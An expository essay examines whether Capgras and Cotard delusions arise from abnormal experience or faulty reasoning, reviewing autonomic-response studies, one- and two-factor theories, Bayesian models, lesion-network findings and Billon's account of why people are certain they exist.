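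Treatment adds to the problem. Nomura and colleagues' patient started taking the antipsychotic lurasidone between his two scans, and they can't rule out that the drug changed the blood flow. Electroconvulsive therapy can also affect brain activity. Researchers could reduce both problems by repeatedly scanning severely depressed patients on similar treatment, some who believe they are dead and some who don't. If they also asked the patients to detect their own heartbeats, they could test Gerrans's account against Billon's. Gerrans should expect the patients who believe they are dead to do much worse than the others. Billon has no reason to expect this, since he thinks these patients still have the sensations but don't experience them as their own.

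## Whether patients feel the missing response

Electrodes on a Capgras patient's fingers can show that his sweat glands respond no more to his wife than to a stranger, but not whether she feels like a stranger to him. Most theorists have assumed that she does. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* explains that, on Ellis and Young's account, the patient has an abnormal experience when he sees a familiar face and forms the delusion in response. But he may feel nothing odd until he already thinks his wife is an impostor. If so, the syndrome shows much less about what emotion adds to conscious experience, because the response he lost was never conscious.

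### A belief out of nowhere

Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2009), in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, argue that Capgras patients are not conscious of the missing response. They imagine a man who has a stroke that only cuts the link between the part of his brain that recognises faces and his autonomic nervous system. He goes into the kitchen, where he expects to find his wife, and sees her, but the usual bodily response doesn't come. His brain searches for an explanation and settles on the hypothesis that the woman is a stranger. He is unaware of both the missing response and the search. The first thing he is conscious of is the belief "That isn't my wife".

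Coltheart and colleagues argue that people aren't conscious of what their autonomic nervous system is doing, so a patient can't be conscious that it has failed to respond. They therefore write of "abnormal data" instead of an abnormal experience. They accept that Capgras patients have strange experiences, such as finding an unknown woman living in their house, but they think the delusion causes these experiences. They don't claim that every delusion begins unconsciously. A patient who keeps hearing a crackling sound in the wall, and decides that it has a special meaning for him, starts from a sound he is aware of.

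They give a similar account of Cotard syndrome. If the autonomic nervous system itself stopped working, the body would respond to nothing, and "I am dead" would explain this, because dead bodies don't respond. When they wrote, nobody had reported measuring autonomic responses in Cotard patients. Coltheart himself later helped to undermine the idea when he and Davies found many published cases of Cotard patients who were anxious, frightened or distressed.

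People can notice a pounding heart or sweaty palms, so the claim that they are never conscious of autonomic activity is too strong. But they are probably not conscious of the slight sweating response to a familiar face. That response is so slow that most people recognise the face long before it peaks, so the feeling of familiarity is unlikely to be a sensation of sweating. The sweating may still be an outward sign of something in the brain that people do feel, just as a high thermometer reading is a sign of a fever that makes a person feel ill.

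Coltheart and colleagues' account depends on bodily responses influencing people without their knowledge, and there is some evidence that they can. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes a gambling game in which players turn over 100 cards, choosing each one from any of four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties leave the player $250 worse off over ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card but leave the player $250 better off. As the game went on, healthy players' skin began to respond in the few seconds before they chose from a bad deck. According to Damasio, this started long before they reported having any idea which decks were bad.

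Damasio admits that the players might have worked out something about the decks first and sweated as a result, though he thinks this less likely. A player who says he has no idea may also feel vaguely uneasy about a deck, in which case the influence would not be wholly unconscious. And even if an unconscious response can lead a player to avoid a deck of cards, that doesn't show that one could lead a patient to decide that his wife is somebody else.

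### A response without the feeling

Covert recognition in prosopagnosia is the clearest evidence that the skin conductance response and the feeling of familiarity are different. *Non-conscious face recognition in patients with face agnosia* (1988) reports that all four patients studied had more frequent and stronger skin responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, although none of them could say that they knew the faces.

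So a person can have the response without any feeling of familiarity that he can report. This doesn't show that a person could lose the response and feel no different, because the response might affect how a face feels only when the viewer also recognises it, and these patients did not.

Garry Young, a researcher at Nottingham Trent University (and not the Andrew Young who developed the 1990 theory), has examined what patients mean when they call a face unfamiliar. People with prosopagnosia and people with Capgras syndrome often describe known faces in the same way, as lacking familiarity, and he argues that their experiences are nevertheless quite distinct. His reasoning starts from recognition and the heightened bodily response, which normally go together. Each syndrome separates the two:

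| | Heightened bodily response | No heightened response |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the face | A healthy man seeing his wife | A man with Capgras syndrome seeing his wife |
| Doesn't recognise the face | A man with prosopagnosia and covert recognition seeing his wife | A healthy man seeing a stranger |

A man with prosopagnosia can't recognize his wife by her face, but once she speaks he knows who she is and has no reason to doubt it. To a man with Capgras syndrome, his wife's face looks exactly as he remembers it, yet something about it seems wrong. *Amending the revisionist model of the Capgras delusion* (Young, 2014) calls this feeling estrangement. It can't be the same as the ordinary unfamiliarity of strangers, because nobody feels estranged from a person they have never met.

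If people with the bodily response and people without it mean different things when they call known faces unfamiliar, their shared use of the word doesn't show that the response has nothing to do with familiarity. But the table shows only how recognition and bodily response can combine. Garry Young also has to assume that the Capgras combination feels like something, and Coltheart and colleagues deny that it does.

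### Four people with frontal damage

Some people recognise familiar faces without the usual skin response, as Capgras patients do, but have no delusion. Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995), in *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, studied four patients with damage on both sides to the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. They recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin responded no more to those faces than to unfamiliar ones. Coltheart and colleagues cite a personal communication from Tranel in May 2008 that such patients still correctly identify their spouses and other relatives.

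These four patients could be better witnesses than anyone with Capgras syndrome, because they have no delusion that might influence their reports. If their families felt the same to them as before, that would be strong evidence that people don't feel the loss of the response. If their families felt strange to them, Garry Young would have four good cases to support his view. Neither the study's abstract nor the message from Tranel, as Coltheart and colleagues report it, mentions how familiar faces felt to the patients.

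Damasio's general description of people with this kind of damage comes closest to an answer. Their skin responds normally to a loud noise, a deep breath, or losing money in the gambling game, but it doesn't respond to pictures of mutilated bodies or social catastrophes. Damasio also observed that they are less able to experience feelings in situations where one would expect emotion. So they may well feel less than other people when they see their families. But they could feel less without feeling that something is wrong, since a person whose emotions are dulled in general may not find any one face odd.

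Phil Corlett, a psychiatry researcher at Yale, thinks the four patients are a poor comparison for Capgras syndrome for a related reason. In *Factor one, familiarity and frontal cortex* (Corlett, 2019), he points out that Tranel and Damasio described the same four people in 1994 and found that they failed to respond to almost anything they saw that was emotionally or personally significant. He argues that this loss is too broad to explain why someone would form a belief about impostors in particular. Replying to a critic, Corlett (2019) accepted that Coltheart and a colleague had mentioned the breadth of the loss as early as 2000, but objected that theorists kept relying on these patients anyway.

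The objection is fair, and it also weakens the case as evidence about feeling. To a man who responds to nothing he sees, his wife doesn't stand out from everything else. Ramachandran used this lack of contrast to explain why people without amygdalas don't notice their loss. But we don't know that Capgras patients differ from the frontal patients in this way. The five whom Ellis, Young and colleagues tested in 1997 responded normally to loud tones, but so do people with ventromedial frontal damage, and nobody showed those five patients pictures of mutilated bodies.

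### When the nerves to the skin fail

In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that carry the brain's signals to the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands gradually degenerate. Coltheart and colleagues cite two studies of people with this disease, who have no autonomic responses and no delusions. They compare these people with Cotard patients because the loss of response is so general. But the loss also includes autonomic responses to familiar people, such as a spouse, so the disease is relevant to Capgras syndrome too.

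Coltheart and colleagues think these people have the abnormal data but are not deluded because they can still evaluate beliefs properly. Another possible explanation is that the man's brain reacts to his wife as it always did, and only the signal to his skin is lost. The disease damages nerves outside the brain, so the areas that recognise faces can still communicate with those involved in emotion. On Damasio's theory, he could still feel the usual emotion, because the brain can either respond to an actual bodily change or produce the corresponding pattern of activity by itself, "as if" the body had changed.

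If this is right, the reaction that matters in Capgras syndrome happens in the brain, and sweating is only the part that researchers can easily measure. A patient could then be unaware of his sweat glands and still feel the loss of the reaction that normally drives them, so the argument that nobody is conscious of the autonomic nervous system would be irrelevant. This doesn't prove that Capgras patients feel the loss, but it means that Coltheart and colleagues can't rule it out by pointing out that people rarely notice themselves sweating.

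### "Just didn't feel like her"

The best direct evidence for a felt change comes from a patient who had temporal lobe surgery for epilepsy. Turner and Coltheart published an interview with her in 2010, and Garry Young makes it central to his argument. After the surgery, when her mother walked into the room, "it was like a picture of her, but it wasn't her". She could see that her mother's hair and expression had not changed. She said it "just didn't feel like her", found this frightening, and wondered whether her family had changed or she had. But she never believed that her mother was an impostor.

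Turner and Coltheart consider that she had the same impairment as a Capgras patient, and that she escaped the delusion because she could still check her thoughts. Garry Young replies that, if so, a Capgras patient should have the strange experience too. Otherwise, it is unclear why the same impairment would produce a vivid feeling of wrongness in her but no feeling at all in the patient.

The question assumes that she had the same impairment, but the interview includes no measurement of her skin's response to her mother. "Cardboard", another word she used, could equally describe derealisation. Her case shows that someone can feel that her mother is not quite her mother while knowing that she is, but not that the missing skin response produces this feeling.

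Coltheart and colleagues face a similar difficulty with the Frégoli delusion, the belief that strangers are familiar people in disguise. They suggest that strangers' faces set off an autonomic response that normally occurs only with familiar faces, and that the patient is unaware of this response. For comparison, they cite a patient who has the same impairment but no delusion, and who experiences strangers' faces as highly familiar. Since that patient is conscious of something, the Frégoli patient might be too, if the comparison is fair.

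Garry Young has another argument, which doesn't depend on the surgical patient. Suppose a man's wife looks, sounds and feels to him exactly as she did yesterday, and the thought "this is not my wife" comes into his head. He ought to dismiss it as one of the absurd thoughts that people have from time to time. Turner and Coltheart answer that the brain normally marks doubtful thoughts before they become conscious, so that they arrive with a sense of doubt. In deluded people this check fails, and the thought arrives with a feeling of conviction.

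Garry Young doesn't think conviction is enough. He cites HS, a man who was paralysed on his left side after a stroke and at first didn't recognise it. Even after he had accepted the paralysis, he sometimes felt that he could get up and walk, and had to tell himself "no I can't". The idea seemed credible to him, but he didn't believe it. Young concludes that a Capgras patient, too, needs more than a credible idea, and that a feeling of estrangement supplies it by giving the idea something to explain.

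This argument is weaker than the one from the surgical patient. HS had recovered enough to reject the idea, whereas a Capgras patient may accept it because he lacks that ability. Ordinary recognition also seems to happen without our noticing any evidence. A man just knows that the woman in the kitchen is his wife. If that belief can form this way, it is not obvious why the belief that she isn't his wife couldn't.

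### Why asking patients later doesn't help much

Garry Young accepts part of Coltheart and colleagues' account, agreeing that an unconscious inference may produce the idea of an impostor. In his first reply to them, *On abductive inference and delusional belief*, he called his own alternative speculation too. In his 2014 version, the idea and the feeling of estrangement enter consciousness together, before any belief forms. The feeling makes sense of the idea, and the patient then accepts the idea because it explains the feeling.

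The belief then changes the experience. Once a man is convinced that the woman is an impostor, he no longer feels estranged from his wife, because he doesn't think he is looking at her. He feels what anyone feels towards a stranger, which seems appropriate to him. *Restating the role of phenomenal experience in the formation and maintenance* (Young, 2008) had already argued that experience helps to keep the delusion going as well as to start it. On the later account, the belief and the experience confirm each other, so the patient has little reason to question either.

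If that is what happens, asking patients why they think someone is an impostor is a poor way to find out what they first felt. Garry Young can accept that few of the North London patients gave unfamiliarity as a reason, because he would expect the original feeling to have gone by the time anyone asked. It would not have helped him much if all of them had mentioned it, either. Coltheart and colleagues also expect patients to find it strange to live with someone they take for a stranger, so a patient may sincerely report a strange feeling that began only after the belief did.

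Recovering patients are somewhat more useful. One man told Turner and Coltheart's examiner that his wife, Mary, could not have suddenly disappeared from the room, so there had to be an explanation. The supposed impostor also knew about things from forty years earlier. Turner and Coltheart think the idea of an impostor still came to him, but he could now reject it. He explained how he had worked out the truth but didn't mention whether Mary felt different, and none of the examiner's published questions were about this.

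### How to find out

The simplest step would be to ask people with ventromedial damage, and people with pure autonomic failure, whether seeing their families feels the same as it used to. The question needs careful wording, because "familiar" can mean either that you know who someone is or that seeing them feels as it should. A patient might find their family familiar only in the first sense.

A better test would ask people about each face while recording their body's response to it. Rapcsak, Kaszniak and colleagues did this in *Dissociation between verbal and autonomic measures of memory following frontal lobe damage*, with a patient who mistook unfamiliar faces for familiar ones. The Lille researchers came close to doing it on a larger scale. In *Implicit Recognition of Familiar and Unfamiliar Faces in Schizophrenia*, they report that twenty healthy people rated the photographs for attractiveness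 and approachability, but not that anyone rated how familiar each face felt. They still assume that a weaker skin response means a weaker feeling of familiarity, which is what needs to be tested.

The most informative faces to show a Capgras patient would be those of people he recognises and doesn't take for impostors, but who produce no skin response in him. He has no delusion about these people that could have changed how they seem to him. If Garry Young is right, at least the friends and relatives among them should seem slightly wrong. Coltheart and colleagues have no reason to expect this.

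Even then, the ratings would come from people who were already deluded about somebody. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying patients having epilepsy surgery, which is scheduled in advance. They could show patients photographs of their families before the operation and soon afterwards, recording skin responses and asking how each person seemed. Some patients might lose the response. If they said more often than the other patients that their mothers "just didn't feel like" themselves, that would be good evidence that people feel the loss. The researchers would also have recorded the feeling before any belief about impostors could produce it.

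## Whether a strange experience is enough to produce the belief

Even if Capgras patients feel something odd when they see their wives or parents, we would still need to know how far the belief goes beyond the feeling. If the experience is enough to produce the belief, anyone who had it would believe in an impostor, so the belief is a good guide to what the experience is like. If patients also reason badly, the experience may be much milder than the belief. A man might feel only that his wife is a little different today, and his claim that she is an impostor would then be better evidence of how he reasons than of how she seems to him. The same applies to patients who say that they are dead.

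### A beard and a tie

The psychologist Brendan Maher argued from the 1970s onwards that deluded people reason normally about abnormal experiences. This is a one-factor theory because only the patient's experience has to be abnormal. Maher saw a delusion as a hypothesis that the patient reaches by the same kind of thinking a scientist uses. Part of his evidence was that researchers had repeatedly failed to find faults of logic in people with schizophrenia. *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion* (Nie, 2023) examines his view in detail.

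Maher thought the experience was a feeling that something has changed. The brain compares what it expects with what it perceives, and when the two don't match, the person feels that something is different without knowing what. The day after Maher shaved off his beard, a colleague noticed something different about him but wrongly decided that it was his tie. On Maher's theory, a Capgras patient has a much more intense and lasting feeling of this kind about his wife, and explains it by supposing that she is someone else.

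The colleague, however, thought of a tie, not an impostor. Nie points out that such feelings are common while beliefs in impostors are very rare, so the patient's feeling must differ from the colleague's in some important way. Maher described it only as "a vague general feeling", which doesn't explain the difference.

Max Coltheart, Martin Davies and others hold that something besides the experience must be abnormal. On their two-factor theory, the first factor, such as the missing response to faces, explains what the delusion is about. The second, a fault in weighing beliefs, explains why the patient accepts and keeps the idea. Their main argument is that some people, such as the four patients with frontal damage, have the first factor without becoming deluded. Depersonalised people who feel as if they were dead could support the same argument about Cotard syndrome.

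### Accepting an impression or explaining it

Neither theory settles what the experience is like. On an explanation account, the man feels something missing or odd when he sees his wife, and comes to believe she is an impostor because that would explain the feeling. On an endorsement account, she already seems to him to be an impostor, and he believes what he seems to see. Coltheart's group has mostly defended the explanation account. Ratcliffe's later view of Capgras syndrome and Billon's view of Cotard syndrome are endorsement accounts.

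An explanation account can assume that the experience has little content, but it must also show why the patient explains the experience so badly. An endorsement account avoids that problem because the patient simply believes what the experience presents. But it requires that an experience can present someone as an impostor, which is a demanding requirement. A man can see that a woman has brown hair and is smiling, but an impostor is someone who pretends to be someone else, and it is hard to say what that would look like when the pretence is perfect.

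It is easier to believe that a woman with the right face could seem to a man not to be his wife than that she could seem to be an impostor. If she seems not to be his wife, he might infer that she is pretending, because she is wearing his wife's clothes and answers to his wife's name. The patient who said after epilepsy surgery that her mother "wasn't her" seems to have had the impression without drawing the inference. A combination of endorsement and explanation is therefore more plausible than either alone. On this view, "she is not my wife" would describe the experience fairly well, while "she is an impostor" would be an inference from it.

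*Strange Beliefs*, a collection of essays on how delusions form, offers another version of endorsement, in which the patient's perception represents the loved one as an impostor only metaphorically. This would help explain why people without delusions say that kissing a husband is "like kissing a table". But they know they are speaking metaphorically, so we would still have to explain why the Capgras patient takes the metaphor literally.

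### If the belief comes first

In 2001 the philosopher John Campbell rejected the assumption, shared by these accounts, that the experience comes before the belief. He argued that a patient who feels no warmth towards his wife is not yet experiencing her as somebody else, and has only a very weak reason to think that she is. He proposed that brain damage produces the belief directly, and that the belief then changes how the patient experiences his wife. He compared such beliefs to assumptions that people normally never test, such as that the world has existed for a long time. This would explain why evidence has so little effect on the delusion.

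If Campbell is right, a patient's strange experience shows what it is like to believe that one's wife is an impostor, but very little about what emotion normally adds to seeing her. His view goes further than that of Coltheart and colleagues, because they treat the belief as an explanation of the missing emotional response, while he doesn't think it explains anything.

That makes it hard for Campbell to explain why damage in so many patients produces this particular belief. The missing response could explain it, but on his account the missing response would have to result from the belief, which the tests with famous faces make unlikely. Some patients also believe in the impostor one day and not the next, which would be odd if the belief were as basic as our assumptions about the age of the world.

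### Ten to one on a stranger

Coltheart and colleagues tried to show that a man who loses the response to his wife's face could rationally conclude that she is a stranger. They used Bayes' theorem, the rule for how confident one should be in a hypothesis after receiving new evidence. For two competing hypotheses, it can be written as:

P(stranger | evidence) / P(wife | evidence) = [P(stranger) / P(wife)] × [P(evidence | stranger) / P(evidence | wife)]

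The first ratio on the right compares how likely the two hypotheses were beforehand, and the second compares how well they predict the evidence, here the missing response. Coltheart and colleagues supposed that the man starts out 1% confident that the woman is a stranger and 99% confident that she is his wife. They gave the missing response a probability of 0.999 if she is a stranger and 0.001 if she is his wife. The odds are then 1/99 × 999, or about ten to one in favour of her being a stranger. They argue that the man's reasoning contains no mistake up to this point.

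This seems to support Maher, but it also implies that the patients with frontal damage should also believe that the woman is a stranger. Coltheart and colleagues conjecture that they do at first, but change their minds when friends tell them that she is their wife or when they notice her wedding ring. Capgras patients disregard the same evidence. The second factor is therefore a failure to revise a belief when new evidence contradicts it.

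A man who is already sure that the woman is a stranger has some reason to be surprised by such evidence. If he is 99% sure, and thinks the probability that his friends would vouch for her is 0.01 if she is a stranger and 0.9 if she is his wife, he should put the overall probability that they will vouch for her at just under 2%. But once they have vouched for her, he should take it into account, and Coltheart and colleagues think the Capgras patient fails to do this. They knew of no study that had checked whether patients with frontal damage have a brief delusion.

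Coltheart and colleagues suggest that the ability to revise beliefs depends on part of the right frontal lobe. They support this with the case of AR, a woman who believed after a stroke that her paralysed left arm was her mother's. When doctors put ice water in her left ear, which activates the right side of the brain, she accepted that the arm was hers. Two hours later, the delusion was back. They infer that damage had weakened her ability to revise beliefs without destroying it. A man with a similarly weakened ability might still dismiss passing odd thoughts but not one that returns whenever he sees his wife, which would explain why some patients have only one delusion. But the water may instead have changed how AR's arm felt to her, in which case her recovery would not be evidence of how she revised beliefs.

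### One impostor every ten years

In *Delusional Inference*, McKay objects that the starting probability of 1% is far too high. At that rate, a man who saw his wife once a day would expect to meet an impostor more than three times a year. McKay lowered the figure to 0.027%, which still means an impostor about once every ten years, and kept the other numbers the same. The probability that the woman is a stranger is then only 21%, so a rational man would still believe that she is his wife.

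The frontal patients' supposed change of mind also raises a problem. If the missing response outweighed what the wife herself said, it is unclear why it wouldn't also outweigh what the friends say, since the response is still missing when they speak.

McKay's most serious objection concerns timing. Someone who can't revise his beliefs in the light of new evidence shouldn't be able to revise them when his emotional response to his wife disappears. For the theory to work, he would have to lose the response, come to believe that a stranger has replaced her, and only then lose the ability to change his mind, before anyone had time to contradict him. Coltheart and colleagues could reply that the fault affects only how he uses evidence from the senses and from other people, not how he uses signals from inside the body. But they would need a reason to think it is limited in this way.

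On McKay's own account, the patient gives too much weight to how well a hypothesis explains the evidence and too little to how likely it was beforehand. McKay models this by replacing each starting probability P with P − x(P − 1/n), where n is the number of hypotheses. If x is 0, the person reasons normally, and as x approaches 1, the starting probabilities become equal. Setting x at only 0.02 raises the starting probability that the familiar-looking person is a stranger from 0.027% to about 1%, and the final probability to 91%. On this account, the bias and the missing response can begin in either order or at the same time, and people with frontal damage may never form the belief.

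### A third possibility

Both calculations allow only two hypotheses, that the woman is a stranger or that she is the man's wife. He might also think that she is his wife and that something is wrong with him. As *Delusions as explanations* points out, brain injury would be a better explanation than the one patients choose. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Chance of a missing response | Probability afterwards |
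|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor has replaced his wife | 0.000001 | 0.95 | About 0.01% |
| She is his wife and his brain is healthy | 0.99 | 0.001 | About 9% |
| She is his wife and his brain is damaged | 0.01 | 0.95 | About 91% |

To get the last column, we multiply the two numbers in each row and divide by the sum of the three products. For brain damage, that is 0.0095 divided by about 0.0105. The missing response makes an impostor about 90 times as likely as before, but the probability is still less than one in ten thousand.

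A more striking experience would not favour the impostor over brain damage, because the missing response is equally likely under either explanation. Damage was 10,000 times as likely as an impostor before the experience, and it remains so afterwards. Whatever the exact ratio, as long as both explanations predict the experience equally well, the man can rationally favour the impostor only if he already thought an impostor was more likely than brain damage.

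McKay's bias does not solve this problem. With x at 0.02, the impostor's probability rises to about 28%, but that of brain damage is still 68%. Even if the man ignored the starting probabilities completely, the two hypotheses would only be equally probable. The bias can explain why he takes the idea of an impostor seriously, but not why he prefers it. He must also fail to think of brain damage, or reject it for some other reason. For example, he may not think of it because the change seems to be in his wife, though a patient whose doctors have told him about his brain injury can hardly have overlooked it. He may also be suspicious of other people, as Andrew Young and Leafhead proposed.

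### Ordinary irrationality

Nie similarly argues that the experience cannot fully explain the delusion, because patients pass over better explanations, such as having had a stroke or no longer loving their wives. Marga Reimer, who defends Maher, had suggested that many people might not find an impostor so implausible, given how many are interested in UFOs or think Elvis may be alive. Nie replies that nobody has shown that patients have unusual general beliefs. WI, who thought he was dead, judged which of 30 famous people were alive as well as eight healthy people did. When Andrew Young asked Capgras patients what they would think if he told them an impostor had replaced his own wife, they often answered that it would be absurd or a sign of madness.

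Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2024), in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion, Again*, answer that one-factor theorists never held that the experience was sufficient. A "factor" in this debate is a departure from what is normal, so normal differences between people don't count as factors, even when they affect what people believe. Some people are suspicious, some trust their own experience more than other people's word, and some are so relieved to have found an explanation that they won't give it up. A woman whose partner abuses her may believe he loves her even though she sees that the evidence is against it. People who have the strange experience without the delusion may be less suspicious or less stubborn.

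This is a good reply to the argument from people without delusions, but it makes the one-factor theory harder to test, because almost any fault in reasoning could count as ordinary irrationality. To limit this, Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof suggest that a way of forming beliefs is abnormal if it is much more resistant to correction than we would expect in people who had such experiences. Applying this test requires knowing how people in general respond to the experience, but it isn't certain that anyone without a delusion has had it.

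Experiments on reasoning don't settle the matter. In a 1988 study that McKay describes, experimenters drew coloured beads from one of two hidden jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 yellow ones, and the other with the reverse. Participants could see up to 20 beads before deciding which jar the beads came from, but nearly half of the deluded patients decided after one. If both jars are equally likely at the start, a single red bead makes the mostly red jar 85% likely, so deciding after one bead is not necessarily hasty.

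Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof note that deluded people may follow Bayes' theorem more closely than healthy people, who are too cautious, and that both groups jump to conclusions on emotional subjects. Besides, a patient who jumps to conclusions should give up his delusion as soon as someone tells him it is false. To explain why he doesn't, two-factor theorists also need a bias against contrary evidence, but that bias should have made him resist the evidence that his wife had been replaced.

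Nie (2025), in *One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion*, denies having defended the two-factor theory in particular. The claim was only that Maher's account leaves out at least one abnormality. Nie does think the evidence favours two factors, because studies have linked faults in reasoning to delusions, whereas nobody has shown that patients' experiences are as profound as one-factor theorists suppose. The point about experience is fair, but the point about reasoning is weaker, because much of the evidence comes from people with schizophrenia and none of it shows that the faults cause the delusions.

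The two sides disagree less than the names of their theories suggest. Both accept that something besides the experience helps to produce the belief, so on either view a patient's belief can be much stranger than his experience. They disagree about whether this other factor is abnormal.

### Corlett's challenge

The argument from people without delusions works only if those people have the same first factor as the patients with delusions. Phil Corlett doubts that the four people with frontal damage do, because they have lost much more than the response to familiar faces. If he is right, their cases don't show that the narrower loss in Capgras syndrome is insufficient to produce the delusion. In reply to a related criticism, Nie says the argument doesn't require the two factors to depend on separate parts of the brain. That is correct, but it doesn't answer Corlett's point about how broad the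 loss is.

Corlett's own theory concerns prediction errors, the signals the brain produces when events differ from what a person expected. These signals normally prompt people to update their beliefs. If the brain produces them when nothing surprising has happened, ordinary things seem important and people change their beliefs to make sense of them. In a 2007 experiment by Corlett and colleagues, which McKay summarises, people learned which foods led to allergic reactions and then saw results that either confirmed or contradicted what they had learned. In healthy people, part of the right prefrontal cortex responded more to the surprising results. In deluded patients, it responded about equally to both, and the difference was smaller in patients with more severe delusions.

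On this theory, a single fault affects both experience and belief, so it makes little sense to ask whether the experience is enough. McKay also cites a 2010 report by Corlett and two colleagues that the drug ketamine induced Capgras syndrome in a healthy person. This suggests that the delusion can develop without a long-standing fault in reasoning. But ketamine could have disturbed both the person's experience and their reasoning.

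McKay tries to combine the theories. The missing response would produce a prediction error, and the second factor would amplify it. Either might then cause a delusion on its own if it were strong enough. However, McKay and Martin Davies both want to distinguish perception from belief. Someone who learns that a visual illusion is false still sees it, but isn't deluded. Depersonalised people are in much the same position.

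### One injury and two brain regions

If there are two factors, the damage that causes these delusions might affect two separate brain regions. In 2017, Darby and colleagues looked for this pattern in 17 people who had developed delusions about doubles or mistaken identity after localized brain damage. Some of the delusions concerned places, pets or objects, so not all of these people had Capgras syndrome. The location of the damage differed from person to person, so the researchers used scans of healthy people to find which other regions normally work together with each damaged area.

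All 17 areas were connected to the left retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, which was undamaged in all 17 patients. According to *Rapid Eye Movements in Sleep Furnish a Unique Probe into the Ontogenetic and Phylogenetic Development of the Visual Brain*, it was the only region connected to all 17 areas and is also the region most likely to respond to familiar people, places and things. Sixteen of the 17 areas were also connected to a right frontal region that responds when events violate people's expectations, which Darby and colleagues regard as part of evaluating beliefs. Areas whose damage had caused other kinds of delusion were connected to the frontal region but not to the retrosplenial cortex.

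This fits the two-factor theory well, since one region would explain what the delusion is about and the other why the patient accepts it. It also suggests that one injury can disturb both at once, which fits McKay's account better than one in which the patient must form the belief before losing the ability to revise it. But Corlett's theory also predicts abnormal responses to unexpected events. Because the study used data on connections in healthy people, it doesn't show that either region was working abnormally in the patients.

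Kakegawa, Isono and colleagues (2020), in *Incidence and lesions causative of delusional misidentification syndrome after stroke*, looked for delusional misidentification in 874 first-stroke patients on the rehabilitation wards of two Japanese hospitals. None had Capgras syndrome. Ten had the Frégoli delusion, and all ten had damage on the right side of the brain, although more of the 874 had damage on the left. Compared with 24 patients who had right-sided damage but no such delusion, the ten had more damage around the uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the front of the temporal lobe with the lower part of the frontal lobe.

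The location fits the idea of a break between recognising people and evaluating beliefs about them. But the patients with the delusion did not score significantly worse than the comparison group on a short test of frontal-lobe functions. One man scored 17 out of 18 on this test and 29 out of 30 on a general test of mental functioning, yet he mistook a nurse for his wife and a roommate for a neighbour. If he had a second factor, these tests didn't detect it.

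Kakegawa and colleagues suggest that the setting may also affect what patients believe. A patient in a hospital ward is surrounded by strangers he could mistake for acquaintances, whereas a patient at home mostly sees his family. So the content of a delusion may depend partly on who is around, as well as on what the patient experiences.

Scans of one person over several years can show what changed when the delusion began. In *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy*, Schroeter, Albrecht and colleagues (2020) followed a woman with a form of Alzheimer's disease that mainly damages the back of the brain. At her first scan, at age 57, an area on the right side that helps recognise faces had already shrunk. Eight months later, she failed tests of face recognition. The delusion appeared only in the 14 months before her last scan, at age 62. That scan showed new shrinkage in the right posterior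 cingulate and precuneus, near the familiarity region in Darby's study, and in part of the right frontal lobe.

On a two-factor reading, the damage to face recognition was not enough to cause the delusion, which began only when the disease reached the frontal lobe. However, both newly affected regions had been shrinking steadily, with no sudden drop in size when the delusion appeared. By then the woman scored only 4 out of 30 on the general test of mental functioning, which means many other abilities had failed too. It is also doubtful that she had a typical Capgras delusion, because she could barely see and took her husband for a threatening stranger instead of an exact double.

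Her episodes lasted about an hour a day, and her husband could end one by phoning their children or a friend, who assured her that he was her husband. Even with severe dementia, she could accept other people's word against her own belief, so she seemed able to take in contrary evidence. Coltheart and colleagues allow that a delusion may fade while others argue against it and return when they stop. But the woman began to have epileptic seizures four months after the last scan, so brief disturbances of brain activity may have caused the earlier episodes as well. The delusion disappeared after doctors gave her drugs for seizures and psychosis, but by then she scored 2 out of 30 and may have been too ill to have it.

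## Whether someone can be conscious without seeming to exist

The evil genius in Descartes's story could deceive him about almost anything, but not into falsely believing that he was thinking or that he existed, because he would have to think, and so exist, to be deceived. Philosophers call this argument the cogito, from the Latin for "I think", and most people who consider it find the conclusion as certain as anything they know. Yet some Cotard patients deny both that they think and that they exist, often in fluent sentences. One of Hesnard's patients, a man with schizophrenia, reversed the argument, saying that because nothing could prove that he was thinking, "I cannot know whether I exist".

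Billon separates two problems that such patients raise. The logical problem is how anyone can consistently say that they do not exist. The problem about experience is how it could seem to anyone that they do not exist. Solving one doesn't automatically solve the other, since a patient might find a consistent way to deny existing without it ever seeming true to him, and it might seem true to someone who could not say it without contradiction.

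### Why "I exist" seems certain

*Why are we certain that we exist?* (Billon, 2014) compares three explanations of why the cogito convinces people. Two rely on reasoning and the meaning of words, and the third relies on experience.

According to one explanation of why people can be certain that they are thinking, "I am thinking" resembles "I am saying something", which is true whenever anyone says it aloud. Even doubting that one is thinking is a way of thinking. This isn't enough for certainty, because "Descartes is thinking" was also true whenever Descartes thought it, yet he doubted that. So the explanation also relies on a rule from the philosopher G. E. Moore that nobody can rationally believe something of the form "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Suppose a woman believes that she is not thinking. If she is rational and considers the matter, she will recognise that she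 believes this. But believing is a kind of thinking, so she has to accept that she is thinking.

Another explanation relies on the meaning of "I", which refers to whoever is thinking the thought containing it. "I exist" then amounts to "the thinker of this thought exists", so it can't be false when someone thinks it, just as "I am here now" can't be false when someone says it.

Neither explanation refers to experience. Billon points out that a robot with no experience could go through the reasoning about "I am thinking" and become certain that it exists.

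He prefers the explanation based on experience. To seem to be in pain is to be in pain, so an evil genius could not produce one without the other. A person can misdescribe an experience, for example by calling a tickle a pain, but she can hardly be wrong that she is experiencing something. Her experiences also normally seem to be hers. She is therefore certain that there is an experience, that it is hers, and that she exists to have it. If her certainty comes from this, she could lose it when her experiences stopped seeming to be hers, however well she reasoned.

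If our certainty that we exist comes from reasoning, people who doubt that they exist must reason badly or misunderstand their own words, but if it comes from experience, their experience must be abnormal. Billon argues that their experience is clearly abnormal and their reasoning is good enough, which favours his explanation that the certainty comes from experience.

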